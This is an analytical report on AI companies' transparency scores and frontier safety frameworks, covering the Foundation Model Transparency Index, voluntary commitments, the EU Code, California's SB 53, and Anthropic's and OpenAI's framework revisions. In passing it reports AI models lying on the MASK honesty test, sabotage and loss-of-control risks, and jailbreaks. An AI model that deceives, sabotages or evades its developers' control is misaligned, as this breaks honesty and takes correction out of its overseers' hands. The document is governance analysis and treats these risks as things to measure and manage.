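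The criteria stayed the same in 2024, and scores rose because the researchers changed how they collected information. Of the three companies scored on the same model as before, AI21 gained 50 points, Meta six and OpenAI one. AI21's model was no more open to inspection than six months earlier, but the company had now answered a list of questions about it. Bommasani and colleagues found that the 14 developers disclosed previously non-public information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. A low score in 2023 could therefore mean either that a company was secretive or that nobody had asked it for the information.

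### Why the average fell

Most of the fall from 58 to 41 comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored, so it is weak evidence that companies had only learned to meet the old criteria. The nine companies in the table averaged 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a drop of six points instead of 17. The five developers that left the index had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged between 21 and 22.

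Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Microsoft, which took part in 2024, declined in 2025. One company said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency doesn't suit firms that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

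Two of the nine companies, Anthropic and Mistral, didn't write their own reports in 2025, so the researchers wrote them from public sources. The average score of the other seven fell from 56 in 2024 to 54 in 2025. Five of those companies' scores fell, but IBM and Writer together gained almost as much as the five lost.

Scores seem to depend a good deal on who writes the report. In 2025, companies that wrote their own averaged 54, and those that left it to the researchers averaged 25. Companies that write their own reports can publish new facts in them, but they may also be more open in general. Wan and colleagues checked six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a model's terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six on these, compared with 3.5 for the others. So the companies that wrote their own were probably more open to begin with,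 though by less than the total scores suggest.

Companies could also respond to their initial scores, and these responses raised scores by almost ten points on average. AI21 gained 19 points this way, going from 47 to 66.

Some criteria became stricter. A company used to earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do. Now it has to list the abilities it trained for in the later stages of development. To claim that outsiders can reproduce a test, it has to publish the code and the prompts. Other criteria became easier. Several now cover only a company's five largest data sources, and some can be met by stating that a contract forbids disclosure. In 2024 AI21 earned nothing for saying that its contracts kept it from publishing its labor protections, but a year later it earned a point for saying much the same about what it pays for licensed data. It's impossible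 to tell from the totals how much harder the list became overall.

All nine companies also had a new flagship model in 2025, which makes Mistral's 37-point fall especially hard to interpret. In 2024 the researchers scored Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download, using a report that Mistral wrote. In 2025 they scored Mistral Medium 3, whose weights are not public, and wrote the report themselves. Mistral lost all 15 of its points on data, labor and computing power, but nobody can say how many it would have kept if it had written its own report again.

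Meta's fall is stronger evidence of a real retreat, because Meta wrote its own report both times and released its model's weights both times. It published no technical report for Llama 4 and did not disclose which behaviors the model should avoid, which it had done for Llama 2. One of the losses that Wan and colleagues list is debatable. Meta gave the number of chips it used for Llama 2 and the total hours of chip time for Llama 4, and the hours are probably more useful for estimating how much computing went into a model.

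### What AI21 stopped disclosing

Readers can use AI21's two reports to distinguish information the company withdrew from information that no longer met the criteria. The 2025 answers come from Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* and from Wan and colleagues.

| Subject | 2024 (Jurassic-2 model) | 2025 (Jamba 1.6 model) | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | 6 × 10²³ operations | Not disclosed | Lost |
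| Training time | 8 weeks | Not disclosed | Lost |
| Energy | 570,000 to 760,000 kWh | No figure | Lost |
| Carbon emissions | A rough range | No figure | Lost |
| Size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) | Gave the size of the model instead | Lost |
| Chips | 768 from Nvidia, 2,048 from Google | About 1,500, roughly 60% from Nvidia | Kept |
| Owner of the chips | Amazon and Google | Amazon and Google | Kept |
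| Languages in the training data | No separate indicator | 80% English, 20% unknown | Not earned |

The new criteria can't explain the first four losses, because AI21 gave no figure that could have passed under either version. In its answer about the size of the training data, AI21 may have been withdrawing a disclosure or may have misread the question. In the last row, AI21 disclosed something that its 2024 answer on data sources had not included, but it did not earn the point. The new indicator also requires a company to explain how it identified the languages, and AI21 said only that it used an internal tool.

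If AI21 had given adequate figures for all five lost items, it would have scored 71, four points below its 2024 score. Withdrawal may therefore explain about five of the nine points it lost.

AI21 seems to have done more than learn the old list. It lost five of the seven familiar points in the table, but earned 11 of the 12 points for explaining how it acquires data, a part of the list that Wan and colleagues had reorganized and expanded. It also said that its data annotators work in Israel and earn $60,000 to $150,000 a year, after disclosing neither their pay nor their location in 2024. This information may have been easier to disclose in 2025, because AI21 said that its own staff created the data, whereas an outside vendor had created it in 2024.

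AI21 gave no reason for withholding its training figures. Google, which also withholds them, told the researchers that such numbers could help competitors work out its methods. AI21 may have the same worry, or the person who filled in the form may not have had the figures.

### Familiar and unfamiliar indicators

To look for a new-item gap in the index, an analyst would compare, for each of the nine companies, the change in its score on the unchanged indicators with its results on the tightened and new ones. Losing points on the unchanged indicators would suggest that a company had become less open, rather than that it was unprepared for the new criteria.

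Most of the data for this comparison is public. The Foundation Model Transparency Index's repository contains each developer's score on every indicator for 2024, and CRFM has published the individual company reports for 2025. But the text of the 2025 paper doesn't name the nine unchanged indicators, and it gives only examples of how companies' answers to them changed. It gives no company's total for those nine, for the 36 adapted indicators, or for the 55 new ones. Nobody appears to have published the full comparison.

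The scores that Wan and colleagues give for groups of indicators allow a rough test. They describe the nine indicators on computing as largely the same as before, and the seven on monitoring a model after release as completely new. The nine companies averaged 30% on computing and 62% on monitoring. OpenAI earned no points on computing and five of the seven on monitoring. Companies thus did better on the unfamiliar subject, the reverse of what we would expect from checklist compliance.

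This probably has more to do with the subjects than with the companies. The monitoring indicators cover things like rewards for people who report flaws, which a company has to publicize if it wants anyone to use them. Publishing figures on computing may help a competitor. The same nine companies averaged only 33% on the five indicators about how much people use a model and for what, four of which were new. Scores seem to depend more on whether a disclosure is commercially awkward than on whether the indicator is new.

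Even the full comparison would rest on little evidence. Only nine indicators were unchanged, so losing one lowers a company's pass rate by 11 percentage points. If answers are correlated at 0.3, the nine indicators are equivalent to fewer than three independent observations under the design effect formula. The companies' results aren't very independent either, since OpenAI and Anthropic received the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators.

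Companies had four to six weeks to prepare their answers to the new indicators. Their models were already on the market, so they couldn't change how they had trained them, but they could look up the facts and decide which to publish. A failure on a new indicator may therefore reflect what a company was willing to disclose more than what it had done. The initial scores, before companies negotiated over them, would better measure how ready each company was, but the paper reports only how much scores changed afterward.

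### IBM's 95

IBM's score rose 31 points to 95, the highest in any edition, even though several criteria had become stricter. It earned every point on data, labor and computing power, and it disclosed six things that no other company did. The other companies were scored on the same criteria, so the difficulty of the criteria can't explain IBM's lead.

IBM had also studied what the researchers wanted. The 2025 form came with an example of a good answer for each indicator, and Wan and colleagues say that almost every IBM answer follows the example's format. AI21 sometimes followed the wording too. Its answer on why it uses computer-generated data is nearly the example sentence with the names of its own models filled in. Such an answer can be true, and the researchers provided examples because they wanted clear answers. But a company could copy an example without checking whether it was accurate,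 and the index has no independent checkers like the engineers who re-measured pollution in Gujarat.

Some of IBM's answers contain facts that it could not have copied, such as the cost of its model, which it put at about $10 million and broke down by stage. Writer, which also sells to businesses, was the only other company to disclose its cost. IBM may be open because its customers want to know what they are buying, or because publishing the recipe for a fairly cheap model reveals little of value. Stanford's center has partnerships with IBM and Google, which Wan and colleagues say didn't affect the scores.

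Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice for AI models averaged 11 points more than the rest, though the code was probably too recent to have caused the difference.

No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026. If the researchers reuse the 2025 list, scores will probably rise, as they did in the school district once teachers knew the new test. Wan and colleagues expect more disclosure about training data in particular, because European law now requires a public summary of that data and they designed the new indicators to match the official template.

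## How did AI companies respond when outside bodies set requirements for their frameworks?

Since 2023, governments have asked AI companies for more than the disclosures scored in the transparency index, first through voluntary promises and later through law. Most of the requirements concern the companies' frontier safety frameworks.

| Requirement | Applies from | What was new | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
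| White House commitments | July 2023 | Outside testing, secure model weights, watermarks, public reporting | Voluntary |
| Seoul commitments | February 2025 (deadline) | A published framework with risk thresholds | Voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Four named risks, measurable risk tiers, outside evaluators | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
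| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A duty to follow one's own published framework | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | More detailed frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | State law |

Most of these requirements were probably familiar to the leading companies. The Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compared state bills with other approaches up to June 2026 and found that the strictest bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A company can usually meet a requirement modeled on its own policy without changing anything, so companies' responses are informative only for the few requirements they weren't already meeting.

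### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which set up no way to check whether they kept them. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to let outsiders attack their models to find flaws, to guard the weights of unreleased models, to watermark AI-made sound and images, and to report publicly on what their models can do.

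In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each one against evidence that each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers marked every item separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the marks, and the team then settled the rest. The 16 companies scored about 53% on average, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple.

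All 16 companies report what their models can do, which also helps them market the models. The average score for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that don't generate audio or images passed automatically, but the eight that do still averaged 84%. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% matches their scores for individual companies. A company could have scored zero despite protecting its weights, because publishing the details of its security can help a thief. Some of the 16 companies also hardly develop models at all.

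The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. It counted evidence from the start of 2023, six months before anyone signed, so companies could earn points for work they had already done. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices fitted the commitments better to begin with. Similarly, the firms that switched to the new COSO framework on time already had better controls.

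The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, so skill at documentation may explain some of its members' lead.

### Frameworks by a deadline

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 gave companies until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. Companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Only four companies had published a framework by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). More than half of the frameworks published or announced by November 2025 were from 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The deadline probably led many companies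 to write their frameworks.

Some companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments did not publish a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names only six, among them Mistral AI and Inflection AI.

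Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a fuller, final version in August, six months late. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes the draft as mostly placeholders. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. The draft did contain specific capability thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues note that xAI removed them from the final version. A month before publishing that version, xAI had released Grok 4, a model that exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. It did so without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing its results.

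The August version did set one clear limit. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, but a single result just under the limit proves little. xAI's compliance on this item looks ceremonial, mainly because of the coding model. xAI had written the rule only a week earlier and could have included an exception.

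### What the frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the paper's 2026 revision, the median score is 18%, and the highest is Anthropic's 34%. A framework that combined the best provision from any company on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could score much higher by adopting one another's provisions.

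Only Anthropic describes in any detail a senior executive in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 frameworks score zero on internal audit. The research on American employers found that compliance officers without authority achieved little, so these gaps may matter more than a low average score.

Eight companies appear in both this study and the one on the White House commitments.

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework |
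|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The drop from the first column to the second is not a new-item gap, because Wang and colleagues accepted evidence from any company document, while Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, gave partial marks and used a deliberately demanding benchmark. The order of the companies is more informative. It is nearly the same in both columns, so these companies' scores seem to reflect something more general than familiarity with one list. That could simply be how much a company writes about safety, since both studies rely on what companies publish.

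Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A company with strong practices would score badly if its framework were short, and a company that ignored its own detailed promises would score well. They also check only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could get full marks for a threshold it had set too high to catch anything. Their employer, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%.

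### The European code

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that follows it gets a legal presumption that it complies with the Act, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The Code requires a safety framework with measurable risk tiers and thresholds for unacceptable risk. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), it gives too little guidance on how to turn these into a working system.

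OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all signed the safety chapter. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*. The Act still applies to Meta. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff, explains that a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's and explaining the gaps. It may also face more requests for information.

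The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) reports that Meta also lobbied against a stricter California bill in 2024 and opposed the RAISE Act through industry groups. Yet Meta's framework scored 21%, about the same as Google's and higher than xAI's 16%, partly because it describes concrete scenarios in which Meta's models might cause a catastrophe. Refusing to sign is therefore weak evidence that a company's framework is poor.

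To use the Code as a test, an analyst needs to know which of its requirements companies already met. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al.), published in July 2025, just before the Code took effect, collects quotations from company documents relevant to the Code's safety and security measures. It separately lists the measures with fewer than three quotations. Companies had probably already adopted the measures with many quotations, at least on paper, so the measures on that list are the best candidates for a test. The baseline is imperfect, since OpenAI says it contributed to the Code, and companies may have adjusted some of the quoted documents with the Code in mind.

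The Code requires signatories to assess and manage four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation, such as using a model to sway an election. Most companies' frameworks already covered some of the first three, but Stelling and colleagues found that only Google DeepMind's covered manipulation as well as the other main risks. The manipulation requirement was unfamiliar to most companies and is easy to follow through later documents, so how Anthropic and OpenAI dealt with it is a small test of how they respond to a new requirement.

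### California's law

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's main duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk.

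The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. That bill would have required yearly audits by independent assessors and set penalties as a share of computing costs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 has neither provision. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the law doesn't specify what standards or methods a framework must contain. But the law does require a company to follow the framework it writes and, if it changes the framework, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

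Under such a law, the state can fine a company for breaking any specific promise in its framework, while a vague promise carries little risk. A company that wants to keep its detailed safety policy without that legal risk can write a second, more general document for the state.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it had introduced in 2023, and published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025. It was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The table compares the two frameworks as they stood in July 2026, after Anthropic had rewritten the voluntary one.

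| | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Anthropic's view of best practice | Compliance with SB 53 and other rules |
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Safeguards | At least the current protections for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons | Risk tiers with no binding safeguards attached, according to the Midas Project |
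| Penalty for breaking it | Damage to Anthropic's reputation | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| Outside check | Yearly review of the main procedural promises | None required by SB 53 |

The Midas Project complains that Anthropic is legally bound only by a vague document and not by its more detailed promises. Gallagher calls the compliance framework significantly thinner and says an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to satisfy. When the compliance framework came out, the voluntary policy still committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place, but Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

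Anthropic explains the division differently. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says that the voluntary policy describes what best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. It also says that much of the compliance framework grew out of practices the company had followed for years.

The Midas Project seems right about the promises. When Stelling and colleagues had to choose one of the two documents to score, they chose the older version of the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. The compliance framework does cover more risks, since version 3.0 of the voluntary policy has no thresholds for cyberattacks or for radiological and nuclear weapons. But neither text can show whether Anthropic's motive was to make the compliance framework easy to pass. Even a careful company's lawyers might advise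 it not to promise the state more than the law requires.

The division also weakened a benefit that Anthropic had claimed for the law. In December the company wrote that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it openly abandoned the pause commitment and gave its reasons, but SB 53's requirement to justify changes apparently didn't apply, because the commitment was in the voluntary document. The law does cover some of what Anthropic says outside its compliance framework, because it penalizes false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

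Anthropic added manipulation only where outside rules required it. Its December announcement, which was about SB 53, doesn't mention manipulation among the risks in the compliance framework, and SB 53 doesn't require companies to cover it. By July 23, 2026, shortly before the European Commission could begin enforcing the Code, Anthropic's transparency page listed manipulation among the risks the framework covers. Signatories should have been complying since August 2025. Anthropic may have added the risk because enforcement was near, or because it needed that long to work out how to assess it. It had not added manipulation to the thresholds in its voluntary policy.

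### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI made a similar division on May 28, 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect, with a new document called the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It describes itself as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of the California law and the European code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023 and may have served as its legal framework until the new document appeared, continues to set out the company's own approach, including where that goes beyond the law.

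In the new framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model without more safeguards if the model's remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. OpenAI decides what is acceptable through what it calls a holistic judgment of the evidence. Its legal department oversees updates to the framework, and the company promises to publish any major change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

OpenAI describes the more familiar risks in more detail. For cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, it gives three tiers of capability with examples. A model reaches the second tier for weapons if it can help someone with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. Loss of control also has three tiers, but OpenAI calls most of that section exploratory. OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation, although the Code requires measurable ones.

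This is probably the closest thing to a new-item gap in the companies' published responses. OpenAI's stated reason is that monitoring how people use a model after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. That is plausible, because an influence campaign may involve many requests that would seem harmless one at a time. But a company that hadn't thought about manipulation until the Code required it to might also have written an exploratory section. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need to know whether OpenAI was already working on the problem before 2025.

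The new document also commits to less outside testing than the Code requires. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test each new model, unless it is at least as safe as an earlier one. OpenAI's framework says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". For the purposes of the Code, however, this document is only the public summary of a fuller framework, which may commit to more.

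OpenAI's practice may also be better than this sentence suggests. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on July 31, just before enforcement began, the company says it has brought outside experts into its testing for years and works with government institutes in the United States and Britain. Meyer and Rowan described organizations whose paperwork looks better than their work. Fines for breaking one's own policy could have the opposite effect, leading a company to do more than it is willing to promise in a binding document. If so, a framework that promises little is weak evidence that the company does little safety work, and comparing frameworks from before and after SB 53 could make it look as if practice had worsened when only the legal risk had changed.

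In its July account, OpenAI lists safety work that mostly began before the Code: testing before release, published reports on major models, a network of outside testers and the Preparedness Framework. It doesn't identify any test or safeguard that it introduced because the Code required it. A company could truthfully give such an account because its practices were already good, or because it had helped write requirements it already met. OpenAI is also extending its labels and watermarks from images to sound, a change it does link to a separate European code on labeling AI-made content. Outsiders can check some of this work.

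OpenAI also supports the newer state laws. Lehane (2026) writes for the company in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the California, New York and Illinois laws help create a common baseline. The New York law doesn't take effect until 2027, so this support has required little of OpenAI so far.

### Evidence about practice

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework then required safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting in ways its developers didn't intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods. It also said that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and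 Steven Adler, examined the text and concluded that it wasn't ambiguous.

Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. That month it released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later said that it had run additional ones.

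The Google and OpenAI cases show how a company interprets its own rules when a launch depends on them, which scoring a framework can't reveal. In both cases, the company wrote the rule and also decided whether it had broken it. Google may well have run good tests, and OpenAI may have meant its rule to be narrower than it reads.

Sources disagree on whether SB 53 will change that. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, says that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, is more hopeful. It says that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but gives government bodies the power to check their claims. Much depends on how California uses that power.

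Large developers must send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies draw on these summaries for public reports, with sensitive details removed. Outsiders could then compare a company's own assessment of its unreleased models with its framework's plans for handling such risks.

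## What does it show when a company rewrites its own safety framework?

A company that rewrites its own safety framework decides what to change and when, so the revision itself is evidence about its safety practice. When an outside body revises a standard, the evidence is how the company responds. A revision that the organization it applies to has caused or shaped is an endogenous revision. It rarely catches a company unprepared, because few companies will write a rule that they are about to fail. But the rule a company writes can still be informative, because it could have chosen almost any other.

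How much a rewrite shows depends partly on whether it makes the framework stricter or looser. It also depends on timing, because relaxing a rule a week before a launch that would have broken it looks worse than relaxing it when nothing is at stake. If the company publishes its reasons, outsiders can compare them with what happens later. They also need to find out whether the company's practice changed, since a company can rewrite a policy without changing its practice, or change its practice long before it updates the policy.

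### Anthropic's early revisions

Anthropic explains its revisions in unusual detail, which also gives its critics more material to use against it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

With the second version of its policy, in October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of the first. According to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), it had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some of the tests in the policy without amending the policy. Some tests didn't use basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and Anthropic hadn't designed the tests in one area to establish the safety margin the policy required. It began tracking the missing techniques, but it dealt with the other shortfalls by changing the rules. It extended the deadline from three months to six, clarified when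 it could replace a test, and dropped the fixed margin.

A skeptic would say Anthropic moved the rules toward what it was already doing. Anthropic says the three-month deadline made its teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones, roughly as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict. A three-day delay probably harmed nobody, and Anthropic reported the lapses itself.

The revision of May 14, 2025 is harder to defend because of its timing. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which are for models that might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They include security against theft of the model's weights. Under the old policy, the only insiders Anthropic was explicitly excused from guarding against were highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised. The new version excused it from guarding against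 any sophisticated insider.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that people who want help with a weapon are more likely to get it by tricking the model than by stealing its weights, which few employees could do anyway.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the exception seemed to cover any employee with access to systems that process the weights, and that outsiders didn't know how many employees that was. Criminal hackers often break in through an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own staff may not be able to stop them either. Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic's existing security met the new wording but not the old, in which case the company might have been breaking its policy until it changed the text. He allowed for innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that were too burdensome to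 keep up. One reader replied that a company may understand a risk better as a deadline approaches and honestly conclude that it set the bar too high. Greenblatt answered that a late change leaves outsiders no time to object.

A later account from inside the company supports part of this suspicion. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes in a personal capacity that Anthropic's staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorized access, which he calls unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met. His account suggests that the company couldn't have met the stricter reading in time, though it doesn't show that Anthropic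 broke its policy. In its published explanation for the change, Anthropic mentioned only the level of risk.

### The commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless measures were in place to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped this commitment. It kept Anthropic's existing protections and turned stronger ones, such as security against theft by state-backed attackers, into recommendations for the whole industry.

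In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) says that its tests had not shown clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case to governments and other companies. The political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest requirements might be impossible for one company to meet alone. Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels to be easy to satisfy, but it says that this "would undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. It would also have meant complying with its own rules in name only, so openly dropping the promise was arguably more honest.

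Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reach a similar view, although their first reaction was negative. They point out that the old policy's commitment was never absolute. Anthropic promised strong protections, but an escape clause let it relax them if competitors didn't match them. The new policy starts from weaker protections, which Anthropic promises to strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

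Karnofsky puts less weight on politics and more on how the old policy affected people inside Anthropic. He thinks it worked well when it set an ambitious but achievable target. Anthropic became much better at blocking jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, because the policy made many departments cooperate. The results for security were mixed. Staff concentrated on a few prominent measures, such as limiting how much data could leave the company's network, and may have neglected many small improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

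The higher safety levels worried Karnofsky most. If Anthropic had declared that a model had reached one, the policy could have forced the company to stop work, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models weren't that capable. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to avoid evaluations that might embarrass them. A rule that heavily penalizes an honest test result could have the same effect even on a company that sincerely wants to know the answer.

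The timing also fits a less generous explanation. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to write a formal case for how it had addressed the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one.

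But on the same day in February, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, might commit sabotage. That report covers much of the same material. Version 3.0 then required a broader Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic therefore removed the rule just as it was about to apply but continued much of the work. The model described at the start of this report predicts roughly this behavior from a company with substantive practice.

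Critics had reason to feel misled. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalls Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment and saying that outsiders should hold the company to it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He also writes that a policy like this will not make any leading AI company slow down significantly on its own. If he is right, dropping the promise changed what outsiders could believe about Anthropic more than it changed what Anthropic would do.

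Gallagher quotes a July 2024 essay in which Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient." A prediction like that is better evidence than a claim made after the fact. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, said that events had proved him right to call the policy empty, a reader quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where he had said so in advance.

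### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. The changelog describes the changes, and the table's last column is a judgment about their direction.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (April 2) | Clearer definition of the threshold for automated research; Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Mostly clarification |
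| 3.2 (April 29) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3 (May 26) | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; new rules on reporting between Risk Reports | Unclear |
| 3.4 (July 8) | Narrower threshold for automated research; at least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, instead of all staff with regular clearance; Anthropic must disclose redactions | Mixed |

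The threshold for automated research deserves the most attention. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. Version 3.4 clarifies that if progress from all other sources fell by half and AI models doubled it back to the old rate, this would not count as a dramatic speedup, because overall progress would not have accelerated. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement and that this has proved hard to define.

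That may well be true, but the definition also affects when Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report. The policy requires one only if a model has crossed this threshold and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report, or if the Trust asks for one. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. A narrower definition could therefore delay a review that might otherwise be required soon.

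### What Anthropic did after the rewrite

Version 3.0 also required the roadmap, which lists safety goals with dates. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to report publicly on whether it meets them. They are better evidence of practice than the policy's wording, because the reports can show that Anthropic missed a goal.

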